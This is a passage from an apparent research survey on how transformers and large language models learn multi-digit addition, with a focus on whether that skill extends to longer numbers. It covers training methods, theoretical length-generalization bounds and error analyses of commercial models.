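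The grid-based networks of Papazov and colleagues learn from even more detailed records of every move from one cell to the next. Such a network needs no code for the thousandth column because it reaches that column by moving one cell at a time. This may be why training examples of at most three digits were enough for sums of 2,450 digits. Papazov and colleagues also found that networks trained for longer tended to have lower training loss and to add longer numbers correctly. A small remaining uncertainty about each move would hardly matter in a three-digit sum but could ruin a calculation with thousands of steps.

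### Repeating the same operation

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it may learn a procedure with only enough steps for short inputs. A looped transformer can run the same layers more times on longer inputs. McLeish and colleagues found that looping also helps when the total amount of processing stays the same. They trained models on numbers of up to 20 digits and tested them on sums of numbers with 21 to 100 digits. A standard transformer with Abacus embeddings reached 92.9% accuracy, and looping and feeding the input back in along the way raised this to 99.1%.

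Looping creates the problem of when to stop. If the number of loops in training always equals the number of digits, the network may learn to produce the right answer only after exactly that many loops. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* tests ways to prevent this. The researchers trained networks on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits, with no positional encoding, and tested them at nine lengths from 20 to 60 digits.

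One remedy was to randomly vary the number of loops by up to five in either direction, so that the answer had to be right over a range of loop counts. Another was learned halting, in which a small extra component assigned a probability to each stopping point, and training rewarded stopping points with more accurate answers.

| Loops during training | Accuracy with the best loop count | Accuracy with the method's own stopping rule | Standard deviation between runs, best loop count |
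|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points |
| One per digit | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| One per digit, varied by up to 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| Learned halting | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |

The figures for the best loop count use the correct answers to decide when to stop, so they measure whether a right answer ever appeared rather than the accuracy a user would get. Even by this generous measure, the networks with learned halting averaged 90% only up to 30 digits. Learned halting made addition more accurate and consistent, but did not solve most of the problem with longer sums.

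Another approach is to add a component that works like an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of internal states that reads one symbol at a time. An automaton that tracks carries needs only two states, "no carry" and "carry". If we write them as the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), each column multiplies the current state by one of three matrices:

| Digits in the column sum to | Effect on the carry | Rows of the matrix |
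|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | No carry leaves | (1, 1) and (0, 0) |
| 9 | The incoming carry passes through | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| 10 or more | A carry leaves | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |

The matrix for columns that sum to nine leaves the carry unchanged, so a carry can pass through any number of such columns. A network that uses matrices like these cannot follow the short-carry rule.

*Rational Transductors* describes transformers with a component that learns a matrix for each input token and multiplies the state by it. The design allows several kinds of matrix, including one for abrupt changes of state, and the paper gives addition as an example of these. Because the component reads only the input tokens, it could track carries as in the table only if the two digits of each column arrived together. If the numbers came one after the other, a fixed set of states could not store a first number of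 unlimited length.

The paper's best-known long test, on sequences of 1,000 tokens, was to count the ones in a string of zeros and ones, modulo 5, rather than to add numbers. After training on strings of length 40, the new design was still more than 99% accurate at 1,000, while a standard transformer fell to about 20%, which is chance. The standard transformer used absolute position codes, and the codes for positions beyond 40 still had their random starting values, so its failure is weak evidence about transformers with a better encoding.

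### Dependence on the random seed

Even a network with well-chosen formats and encodings may learn to add longer numbers in one training run and fail in the next. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* describes an experiment in which ten networks were trained on the same sums in the same order, with only the starting weights changed. All ten were perfect at the lengths used in training, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. According to McLeish and colleagues' summary, some were almost perfect at 100 digits, while others got nothing right at 90.

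The order of the training sums matters too. In a test of three sets of starting weights and five orders, accuracy varied even between networks with the same starting weights, although some sets of starting weights worked well in nearly any order. Making the networks larger did not noticeably reduce the variation. Weight decay, a technique that keeps weights small, slightly improved the chance of a good run.

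The FIRE networks' errors look more like occasional mistakes than the result of a particular rival rule, such as a short-carry rule. Excluding two runs with almost no right answers, more than 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had a single wrong digit. Errors were about equally common with and without carries, and overall they were spread fairly evenly across the columns. Networks that handled position in other ways often stopped too early, which suggests that they had learned something about the length of the answer.

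Later methods seem to have made results depend less on the random seed, but there is only weak evidence that any of them removed the dependence. McLeish and colleagues report fairly consistent results between runs, and all five of their networks did well at 120 digits. But even if only 55% of such training runs succeeded, all five would succeed about one time in twenty. Cho and colleagues report medians over eight runs, and the median could be above 95% even if three runs failed. Hou and colleagues trained their Turing programs with five seeds and found significant variation on longer sums, although less than in the earlier work.

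*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* has by far the most runs, with 32 seeds for addition. Accuracy varied most between runs when the networks used one loop per digit, and it varied by a similar amount when the researchers fixed either the starting weights or the order of the examples. Learned halting reduced this variation by almost three quarters. However, agreement between runs doesn't show that the networks have learned the right rule. Ordinary transformers without loops varied even less, by under one percentage point, because their accuracy fell sharply in every run. On a copying task, learned halting also made the runs more alike but lowered their accuracy.

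### Whether alignment hints give away the algorithm

One objection to index hints, Abacus embeddings and position coupling is that they give the network part of the method it is supposed to learn. Lining up the digits is one step of the school method, and with shared labels a program outside the network does it. McLeish and colleagues suspect that this step is a greater obstacle for a transformer than the adding itself, and *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* makes the same point. The adding involves only finitely many combinations of two digits and a carry.

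Every learner needs some inductive bias, because short sums alone can't single out addition. Children don't discover column addition from a list of answers either. A teacher shows them how to write one number under the other. This is the usual argument for giving networks similar help, but it could also be used to justify programming the carries by hand, so it is more useful to ask what the network still has to learn.

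Shared labels show which digits are in the same column, but not that the network should add them or what it should do with a carry. A network could use the same labels to add each column and ignore all carries, or to follow the short-carry rule. When a network with shared labels adds long numbers correctly, training has selected addition from among the rules that work column by column. Turing programs leave less for the network to learn, because the training data spell out each carry and the order of the steps. The network still has to learn to perform each step and to keep going beyond the lengths it has seen. The records that Papazov and colleagues use also spell out every move.

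The shared labels are also specific to certain tasks. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. Abacus embeddings gave 68.6% accuracy on numbers of up to 30 digits, compared with 55.3% for FIRE. On lists of up to 30 numbers, they gave only 9.7%, compared with 21.4% for FIRE. The labels helped with the place of a digit in a number but not with the place of a number in a list. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that position coupling requires knowing the task's structure in advance.

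The objection matters if we want to know what transformers tend to learn from plain sums, because results with labels can't answer that. It doesn't matter if we want to know which function a particular system computes, since the labels are part of that system, whoever supplied them. Results from one set-up also may not carry over to another. For example, the Abacus-style version of Qwen3-0.6B got only about a third of sums right a few digits past its training range.

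### Why some networks reach thousands of digits

Reported results range from complete failure one digit past the training range to success at several thousand digits. The experiments differ in too many ways to rank the methods by length alone.

| Method | Longest training operands | Tested on | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 16 and 17 digits | 0.1%, average of three runs |
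| Looped transformer with learned halting | 19 binary digits | 20 to 60 binary digits | 39.2%, average of 32 runs |
| Index hints with FIRE | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98%, best of ten runs |
| Turing program | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Abacus embeddings, looped | 20 digits | up to 120 digits | at least 95% in each of five runs |
| Position coupling | 30 digits | 200 digits | over 95%, median of eight runs |
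| Grid-based network | 3 digits | 2,450 digits | all 110 test sums |

The most important difference is probably how a network finds the next digit. Index hints, Abacus embeddings and position coupling all rely on a limited number of position labels. A network trained with 120 labels would probably fail to add 1,000-digit numbers even if it had learned to carry perfectly. A grid-based network reaches the next column by the same move every time, so only the computer's memory limits how many columns it can reach.

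Repeating a local operation isn't enough, though. The Neural GPU also repeats one, but most of the Neural GPUs that Price and colleagues trained on decimal addition failed on long carries. These learned from questions and answers alone, whereas the records used by Papazov and colleagues include what the network should do at each step, so even short sums can teach it how to pass on a carry.

Very long sums also require each step to be extremely accurate. To get 95% of 1,000-digit sums right, a network can make at most about one error in 20,000 digits. The Turing-program network's 98% accuracy at 100 digits corresponds to about one error in 5,000 digits. At that rate, it would get around 82% of 1,000-digit sums right, assuming nothing else went wrong. Small rounding errors can also build up. In the counting experiment in *Rational Transductors*, they slightly reduced accuracy after about 1,000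 multiplications, until the researchers switched to more precise arithmetic.

Some of the failures come from much less favourable training. The index-hint experiments trained on 30 million sums, 600 times as many as Barman and colleagues gave their language models. The plain language models also had to read numbers as ordinary text, with no labels and no record of the steps. When results vary between runs, the best of ten runs will look much better than the average, even with the same training method.

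## When theory predicts that the learned rule will extend

Researchers used trial and error to find most of the training methods that work for addition. Some have also looked for a theory that predicts, before training, whether a network will learn a rule that holds at every length. Most such theories assume that the learner picks the simplest rule that fits the training data. They differ in how they measure simplicity, and their predictions about whether a network will learn addition depend on the measure.

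### Grouping tasks by the memory they need

One early attempt to predict when a learned rule will extend to longer inputs classified tasks instead of rules. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks and grouped the tasks by the kind of memory they require. Regular tasks, the lowest level, need only a fixed number of internal states, while higher levels need a stack or a tape that can hold more as the input grows. Transformers and simple recurrent networks failed on longer inputs whenever the task was not regular, and only networks with an added stack or tape succeeded at the highest levels. Where a design failed, more data and longer training made no real difference, even if the network could fit its training data perfectly.

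Where addition falls in this hierarchy depends on how the numbers are written. Addition is a regular task if the input gives the two digits of each column together, starting with the units, but not if it gives one whole number after the other. The hierarchy is also too coarse to predict which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. Deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones is a regular task, yet transformers usually fail at it on strings longer than those in training.

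### Programs that a transformer can run

RASP is a programming language from 2021 designed around the operations a transformer can perform. Every variable is a sequence with one entry per token. Some operations change each entry separately. Others imitate attention by selecting, for each token, the earlier tokens that meet some condition and combining their values. RASP has no loops or branches because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Sorting takes a single line, which selects the numbers in the list that are larger than the one just written and returns the smallest of them.

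In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) argued that RASP includes programs that a transformer could run but would be unlikely to learn. They defined a restricted version, RASP-L, in which values are small whole numbers and the only operations on positions are comparing two of them and moving to the next or previous one. A program therefore can't calculate, say, the midpoint of the input.

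They conjecture that a transformer will probably extend a task to longer inputs if a single transformer could perform it at every length, the task has a short RASP-L program, and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs. As a rough model, they suggest that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. Varied training data matter even for easy tasks. Networks trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers could count almost perfectly in sequences of 100, but when all the training sequences had the same length, the networks did not extend to longer ones at all.

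Nobody has found a short RASP-L program for ordinary addition. In an unmarked sum, the program would have to calculate the positions of matching digits, which RASP-L doesn't permit. Index hints make this calculation unnecessary, because the program can match the hint letters instead. With hints, there are programs for both digit orders, but the one that writes the units first is much shorter. It works out each carry in three lines, from the previous column's digits and the answer digit already written there. The program that writes the leftmost digit first needs ten lines to work out the carry, because it has to find where each carry chain ends and whether the next digit lies inside one.

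Zhou and colleagues tested this difference on 50-digit sums, training 20 networks for each maximum training length. With index hints, networks using either digit order extended to longer random sums. On sums with the longest possible carry chain, most networks that wrote the units digit first got every answer right once their training included sums of more than 40 digits, while those that wrote the leftmost digit first did not extend at all. The researchers then made every chain length equally common in the training data, and networks using either order extended to the longest chains. The conjecture predicts this result if networks trained on random sums had learned something like the short-carry rule. A program that checks only a column or two for a carry is shorter than one that handles chains of any length.

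But the conjecture is hard to apply in advance. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding the shortest program for a set of data is probably infeasible, so they can't say beforehand how varied the data must be. They also don't claim that a trained network's weights resemble the program. And RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so when nobody has found a program for a task, it is hard to prove that none exists.

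### A guarantee for an idealised learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the conjecture into a theorem about a hypothetical learner. For each length n, this learner considers all transformers that accept inputs of up to n tokens and keeps those that are right on every input of up to n/2 tokens. It then chooses one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible among them. The score rises with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also includes a penalty for attending to distant tokens based on position alone.

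The theorem applies when one fixed procedure performs the task at every length and uses position only in limited ways, such as looking at neighbouring tokens or treating every second token alike. For such a task, once n is large enough, the rule the learner chooses after fitting inputs of up to n/2 tokens is always right on inputs of up to n tokens.

In the proof, the correct procedure has some fixed score, so the learner never has to choose a transformer with a much higher one. Only finitely many procedures score that low, and each wrong one makes its first mistake at some particular length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include all these first mistakes, only correct procedures remain. The proof shows that such a length exists but gives no way to find it.

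Huang and colleagues used C-RASP, a formally defined relative of RASP, to show which tasks qualify. A C-RASP program can count the earlier tokens that meet a condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. For example, it can decide whether a string has more a's than b's by counting both and comparing the counts. The theorem covers every task that has a C-RASP program with the same limits on the use of position.

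C-RASP also predicted the behaviour of transformers trained in the usual way. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 regular tasks and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols handled strings of 101 to 150 symbols on the 13 tasks but not on the other four. The researchers chose the training settings based on performance up to length 100, so only the strings longer than that were a fair test.

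Addition is not covered by the guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove that in a procedure of the kind the guarantee requires, the amount of information passed from the first half of the input to the second can grow no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. When a long number is added to 0, the answer must repeat that number, which takes about 3.3 bits of information per digit. For a long enough number, that is more than the procedure can pass on, whether it writes the units or the leftmost digit first.

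For addition, the idealised learner therefore has to keep choosing more complex transformers as n grows. It might still get from n/2 to n digits, but it will fail if the test numbers are long enough compared with those in training. The success of index hints is consistent with this, because the theorem concerns all lengths and a fixed list of 102 letters can label only a limited number of columns. The theorem also doesn't cover the specialised encodings that gave the best results on long sums, because it assumes either an ordinary absolute encoding or none. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes similar guarantees for networks whose vocabulary grows during training, as index hints for unlimited lengths would require.

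### How long the training inputs must be

In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) ask how long the training inputs must be for a learner to identify a rule. Their minimum-complexity learner receives every input up to some length N, with the correct answers, and returns the simplest rule that fits. They prove that no other learner can guarantee success with shorter inputs for all rules up to a given complexity. If two such rules agree on every input up to length N, no learner can tell from those inputs which is correct. Once N is long enough that every pair of these rules differs on some input, the data rule out every wrong rule at least as simple as the true one, so the minimum-complexity learner returns the true rule.

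For machines with a fixed number of states, the required length is at most 2c − 2, where c is the number of states the true rule needs. A machine that checks finished sums one column at a time, starting with the units, needs three states: no carry waiting, a carry waiting, and a mistake found. Each column contains the two operand digits and the answer digit, and the machine accepts the sum if it ends with no carry waiting. With c = 3, the required length is at most 4, so correctly marked examples of up to four columns are enough to identify addition.

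Two other rules agree with addition up to three digits, but they need machines with more than the three states that addition needs. A machine that checks sums by the short-carry rule, looking back three columns, needs five states because it must track how far a carry has travelled. A machine that uses the last-three-digits rule needs eight. The minimum-complexity learner would reject both rules even if its training examples had at most three columns, because the addition machine also fits those examples. But the result assumes that the columns are already aligned and that the training data include every possible example. There are 1,000 possible columns, and so a trillion possible sequences of four.

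Chen and colleagues also obtained bounds for simple C-RASP programs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, then showed that no computable bound exists in general for C-RASP programs with two or more layers. They constructed programs that accept a string only if the counts of its different symbols are a whole-number solution to a given equation. If we could compute how long the test strings must be, we could try every string up to that length and find out whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians proved decades ago that no algorithm can determine this for all such equations.

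| Kind of rule | Measure of complexity | Training length that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with a fixed number of states | Number of states, c | 2c − 2 |
| Simple one-layer C-RASP | Largest constant, T | Proportional to T² |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP | T and number of heads, K | T to a power proportional to K |
| General C-RASP, two or more layers | Program size | No computable bound |
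| Transformer with fixed precision throughout | Size and precision | Exponential in a power of these |

The bound for fixed-precision transformers is exponential because a short rule can contain a large number. Yang and colleagues give the example of a program that accepts a string of a's only if it has exactly n of them. When n is one million, it takes only 20 binary digits to write, but only a string of a million a's can distinguish the program from one that rejects everything. Similarly, a rule can match addition except when a number has more than a million digits. This rule is only slightly more complex than addition, but no sum of numbers with a million digits or fewer can rule it out.

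Other researchers have looked for conditions under which less training is enough. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove bounds for one- and two-layer transformers based on whether short training inputs can reproduce the network's internal behaviour on long ones. By this standard, training on short sums isn't enough if only long sums contain the carry chains that matter. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) measures strings by their compressed length, so a million repetitions of one symbol count as short. With this measure, it obtains a polynomial bound instead of an exponential one.

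*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) considers the number of training examples as well as their length. Longer examples can show behaviour that no short example does, and more examples make learning that behaviour more reliable. The paper predicts that, for the same total amount of training text, a few long strings can be more useful than many short ones.

### Simplicity depends on the language

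A rule that is short in one language may be long in another. Zhou and colleagues show this with a task where a transformer reads 20 bits and must decide whether all are 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, and at most one of the first 15 was 0. The data therefore fit both a rule that checks all 20 bits and one that checks only the first 15.

If simplicity means low polynomial degree, the simplest rule is x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₅ − 14, which ignores the last five bits. It equals 1 when the first 15 bits are all 1 and 0 when exactly one of them is 0. In RASP-L, the simplest rule is one line that searches the whole input for a 0, and ignoring the last five bits would take extra code. The trained transformer was right on every test input, including those with a 0 among the last five bits. RASP-L gave the better prediction here, but Zhou and colleagues report that the result doesn't hold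 for networks without attention.

The appropriate language may also depend on the kind of transformer. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) defines n-RASP-L, in which a program can repeat a RASP-L step as many times as the input requires. Ordinary addition can be written in this language. Looped transformers can repeat a step in the same way, and in the paper's tests they generalized to longer inputs better than the other designs.

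The theorem of Chen and colleagues holds for any language that can express the rules, including one that gives Kripke's quus the shortest description. A learner that used this language would choose quus until its training data included a sum with a number of 57 or more. It would then reject quus and, with enough data, reach addition. The learner therefore succeeds eventually in any such language, but the language affects which rule it has learned after training on numbers of a given length.

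For general-purpose programming languages, the choice matters only up to a point. A program in one language can be turned into a program in another by adding a translator, so the lengths of the shortest programs differ by at most a fixed amount. But a translator may well be longer than the clause that separates quus from addition. RASP-L is not a general-purpose language in any case, so this limit doesn't apply to it. To predict what a network will learn, researchers have to find out which language suits its design, and they can do that only by experiment. (Whether simplicity could also make one rule the correct one is a question for philosophers.)

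### From the idealised learner to gradient descent

Real networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little to reduce the errors on a sample of the data. Chen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both study idealised learners instead, because gradient descent is very hard to analyse. The idealised learners are given every input up to a certain length, whereas real networks are trained on only a tiny fraction of them. Unlike gradient descent, the idealised learners also search all the rules for the simplest, and even for machines with a fixed number of states, there is no known fast, general way to find the smallest one.

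The differences between random seeds are direct evidence that networks don't always find the simplest rule. The training data and the network's design determine which rule is simplest, however simplicity is measured, and the seed doesn't affect it. Yet in the index-hint experiments, networks that differed only in their starting weights varied widely in accuracy on longer sums. Unless several rules were equally simple, most of those networks can't have learned the simplest one. Simpler solutions don't always extend better, either. One attention layer is enough to sort a list, but networks that relied on two did better on long lists.

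A network may come close to the shortest program without matching it exactly. Zhou and colleagues gave their counting networks sequences unlike any in training. The networks almost always wrote a number one larger than the last, as the correct program would, whatever came before. But they sometimes ended the sequence too early, especially at lengths beyond those in training.

Still, the theories predict too many results for this to be a coincidence. Networks that wrote the units first learned addition faster and extended it better. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) also treats C-RASP as the most detailed available guide to which tasks transformers will extend, a view with some support from ordinary training. Languages like C-RASP seem to describe a real tendency of gradient descent in transformers, though there can be exceptions.

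For guarantees that cover every rule of a given size, Yang and colleagues are right that their negative results must also apply to gradient descent, because if a learner with every advantage needs impossibly long inputs, a real network will need them too. But such a bound depends on the hardest rules in the class, such as accepting exactly a million a's, and addition may be much easier. Gradient descent could also be biased towards addition from the start and learn it from short sums, as apparently happened in the grid-based networks of Papazov and colleagues.

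### Applying a theorem to one trained network

The theorem of Huang and colleagues can't show that a network trained on sums of up to 20 digits has learned addition. Its guarantee doesn't cover ordinary addition, and even for a task it does cover, nobody could say whether 20 digits was long enough. The theory is more useful for deciding what to test. If the network writes the leftmost digit first, the shortest correct program is long, so the network is likely to learn a rule that loses long carries. If the network has no special labels for columns, a good score at 40 digits is little reason to expect one at 400.

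The bounds on training length could also set how long test inputs need to be, because two rules of limited complexity that agree on every input up to the required length are the same rule. Suppose inspecting the weights showed that a network processes aligned columns exactly as a machine with at most ten states would. If the network agreed with addition on every sequence of up to 18 columns, it would agree at every length. Testing random sums wouldn't be enough, so testers would have to show from the weights that the network treats large groups of columns alike and then test each combination of groups.

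Without such an inspection, a test would need impractically long inputs to be safe. Yang and colleagues point out that a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can tell whether a string contains at least 2^p a's. With 16 bits, such a network could change its behaviour at 65,536 a's, a length that no ordinary test would include.

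## Judging language models that add in text

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained a network only on sums and knew how long the numbers were. A large language model learns from a vast amount of text, and outsiders usually can't find out how long the numbers in its sums were. If the model adds two 40-digit numbers correctly, they can't tell whether those numbers are longer than the ones it was trained to add. As with the small networks, though, there are far too many possible sums for the model to be recalling the answer. Testers can therefore still look for the length at which it starts giving wrong answers, even if they can't say how that length relates to its training.

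The wording of the question also affects accuracy. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, sums both as bare numbers and as word problems. With 16-digit numbers, it got 68% of the bare sums right and 80% of the word problems. The model computes a function of the whole prompt, so its answers may fit addition better with one wording than with another.

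### What does the adding

A language model may answer a sum at once, write out steps first, or pass the numbers to a calculator or a computer program. The part that does the adding is different each time:

| How the model answers | What does the adding | What else can cause a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The network, in the few passes that produce the answer | Misreading the numbers |
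| After written steps | The network together with the text it has written | Miscopying a step, or running out of room |
| With a calculator or code | An ordinary program | Not using the program, or miscopying the numbers |

When a model answers without writing out steps, its number of layers limits how much it can compute for each token. Writing out the steps removes this limit, as a scratchpad does for small networks. When a model uses a calculator, the calculator's program does the carrying, so a right answer is hardly any evidence about the rule in the network's weights.

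*AI-rithmetic* tested several models on 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, and told them to write just the answer. The accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most of the models tested already made some errors at 20 digits. Only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code avoided a large drop. It usually wrote a short Python program to add the numbers, and made errors only when it didn't use the program or copied the result wrongly.

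Some models can work through a problem before they begin the visible reply, so the instruction to write just the answer doesn't fully settle whether the model reasoned first. The scores are also for models from 2025, and later models need their own tests. Readers need to know the exact model behind any such score, whether it could use tools, and whether it reasoned before replying. A product's tools should be on when testing whether its arithmetic is reliable, but they must be off when testing which rule the network has learned.

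### Digits grouped into tokens

The small networks in earlier experiments usually read one digit per token. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, so the last group may have only one or two. For 61234 + 52345, it receives 612|34 and 523|45. The correct answer, 113579, is one digit longer than the operands and divides into 113|579, so its last token covers three columns while the last token of each operand covers two.

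Grouping digits also enlarges the table of steps, from 200 entries for adding one column at a time to two million (1,000 × 1,000 × 2) for adding three. A model could still use the smaller table if it first identified the digits in each token.

*AI-rithmetic* reports that GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the length of the operands was a multiple of three, which left no shorter tokens over. Many of its errors were misalignments, in which the answer began as if one operand had shifted sideways. An answer counted as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which would rarely happen by chance. Claude Opus 4.1 also seems to use three-digit tokens, and its most common shift was three places, or one whole token. The Gemini models seem to use single-digit tokens, and their most common shift was one place.

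However, grouping can't be the only cause of misalignment, because the models that read single digits misaligned numbers more often overall. Longer tokens may even help by leaving fewer items to line up, as long as they are all the same length.

The other common error that *AI-rithmetic* reports is a "close carry". The model carries from a column that totals 9, including any carry into it, or fails to carry from one that totals 10. Misalignment and close carries together account for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 63% of GPT-5's.

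Language models might use a rule that handles only short carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that they decide whether to add a carry by looking only one digit to the right, which isn't enough when the digits in that column sum to nine. A model that strictly followed this rule and guessed in the unclear cases would get about one column in twenty wrong, and fewer than 40% of random 20-digit sums right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8% right on Yan and colleagues' tests of up to 20 digits, so it can't have been following the rule in this form.

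The close-carry category also includes some errors that a one-digit lookahead wouldn't cause, because in about half of all close carries the two digits sum to eight or ten, not nine. *AI-rithmetic* interprets these errors as largely independent slips, because in sums with exactly 15 close carries, the first error tended to fall where independent slips would put it. But the digits of a random sum are themselves independent, so a fixed rule that fails on certain digits could produce a similar pattern. Giving a model the same sum many times would help distinguish these explanations, because a fixed rule should fail on the same sums each time.

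### Changing the order and the symbols

Yan and colleagues looked for signs of a rule without relying on the training range. They tested 12 models from 2024 and early 2025 on numbers up to 2^64, which has 20 digits. In their view, a model that has learned addition should not become more accurate as numbers get longer, should give the same answer to A + B and B + A, and should add equally well when other symbols replace the ten digits. They conclude from these tests that all the models relied on familiar patterns rather than a general rule.

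The change of symbols had by far the largest effect:

| Model | Ordinary digits | Other symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 0.6% |

These results show that the models' skill depends on the usual digits, but the rule they follow for those digits could still be addition. A sum in unfamiliar symbols, like a very long sum, is unlike most of the training text, and it also requires translating each symbol. A child can likewise learn to add in ordinary numerals and still get lost when a sum is written in code.

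Further training on one notation didn't help with the other. When Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on sums in ordinary digits, its accuracy on them rose to 97%, but it got none of the sums in symbols right. When they trained it on symbols instead, its accuracy rose to 31% on symbols and fell from 83% to zero on ordinary digits. The model evidently had no single procedure for both notations, although answering in the wrong notation may explain part of the drop to zero.

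Changing the symbols had less effect on models that write long reasoning before they answer. Yan and colleagues used another language model, Phi-4, to judge whether each model added the digits in each column correctly. The score of an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion weights fell from 20% to 0.1% when the symbols changed. The score of a version trained to reason in the style of DeepSeek R1 fell only from 46% to 40%. Written steps may let a model translate the symbols before it adds.

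The evidence from reversing the operands is weaker than it looks. At temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness in choosing tokens, Qwen2.5-7B got A + B right but B + A wrong in 7,442 of 50,000 pairs. Yan and colleagues count this as a violation of a basic property of addition. But the model got 83% of sums right overall. If its errors on the two orders were unrelated, that accuracy alone would produce about 0.83 × 0.17 × 50,000, or 7,055, such pairs, which is close to the observed count. A careless person who adds by the school method would show the same pattern.

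Repeating each sum is a better test because it shows whether the difference between the two orders persists. Yan and colleagues also asked for each sum ten times at a higher temperature. Qwen2.5-7B was right all ten times in one order and wrong all ten times in the other for only 151 pairs. The much larger Llama3.3-70B did this for 1,771 pairs, or 3.5% of the total. Random errors would rarely be so consistent, so the order of the numbers probably affected how the model added these pairs.

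Yan and colleagues also report that accuracy often fell for numbers of four to six digits and then rose again for eight to ten. They attribute this to models handling different lengths in different ways. That may be right, but a model that used one procedure on three-digit tokens could also do better at some lengths than at slightly shorter ones, as GPT-5 did. The drop and recovery also aren't clear in every model. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on bare sums falls steadily from four to nine digits, then stays near 79% up to 13.

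### A formula for errors that build up

Accuracy can also collapse when a model follows the correct procedure throughout. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, derive a formula for how this could happen. They tested it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which reasoned before answering, using about 200,000 prompts and eight repetitive tasks. For addition, c is the number of digits in each operand. The formula depends on four assumptions:

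- On a given task, the language model behaves like a small transformer whose weights differ slightly from those of one that always answers correctly.
- The model writes a wrong token when the resulting error in its internal output exceeds some threshold, τ.
- The largest error in an answer has q independent parts, each normally distributed around zero. The number q roughly corresponds to how many wrong tokens compete with the right one.
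- The typical size of each part is σc, so it grows in proportion to the length of the numbers, because the network pays some attention to irrelevant digits and the effects add up.

The accuracy a is then the probability that the largest error stays below the threshold:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r = qσ²/τ² measures the noise relative to the threshold. The function γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. When q = 2, the formula simplifies to

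a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.004, close to the fitted value for DeepSeek R1 on plain addition, the formula gives an accuracy of over 99.9% at 5 digits, 92% at 10, 46% at 20 and 14% at 40. If the errors at 10 digits came from independent slips on each digit, accuracy at 20 digits would still be about 84%. The formula could therefore explain sudden drops like those Hou and colleagues found in 2025 models, including Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, even if the models use the same rule at every length.

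On plain addition, the formula fitted Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different algorithms for different lengths, which would violate the first assumption. This is plausible, since *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2b, has no general algorithm even for numbers of up to nine digits. A model that uses several algorithms may still be computing addition.

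To test their explanation, Raju and Netrapalli wrote a new prompt that gave the models an algorithm to follow without using the word "addition". It told the model to split both numbers into digits, reverse them, pair them up, add each pair, deal with the carries and reverse the result, writing out the result of each step. With this prompt, the formula fitted all three models, including Pro.

This supports their explanation but doesn't establish it. They scored only the final sum, so they didn't check whether Pro had carried out the steps. The fitted value of q for Pro was 0.56, and fewer than one direction of error is hard to interpret. A version of the formula in which errors grow with the square root of the length fits about as well across the eight tasks, so the results don't show how the errors build up. A good fit on random sums also can't rule out a rare fault such as losing long carries.

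Raju and Netrapalli also asked the models to multiply numbers of different lengths by 7,869. The formula fitted all three models, but accuracy fell at much shorter lengths than in addition. They then gave Flash a prompt that turned each number into a polynomial, so that a 5 in the hundreds place became 5x². With this prompt, Flash did better than Pro did with the ordinary prompt. The powers of x show which digits belong together, much as index hints do for small networks. But the prompt also told Flash to write out more steps and check them, so the powers of x may not be the only reason it did better.

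### Models given a rule to follow

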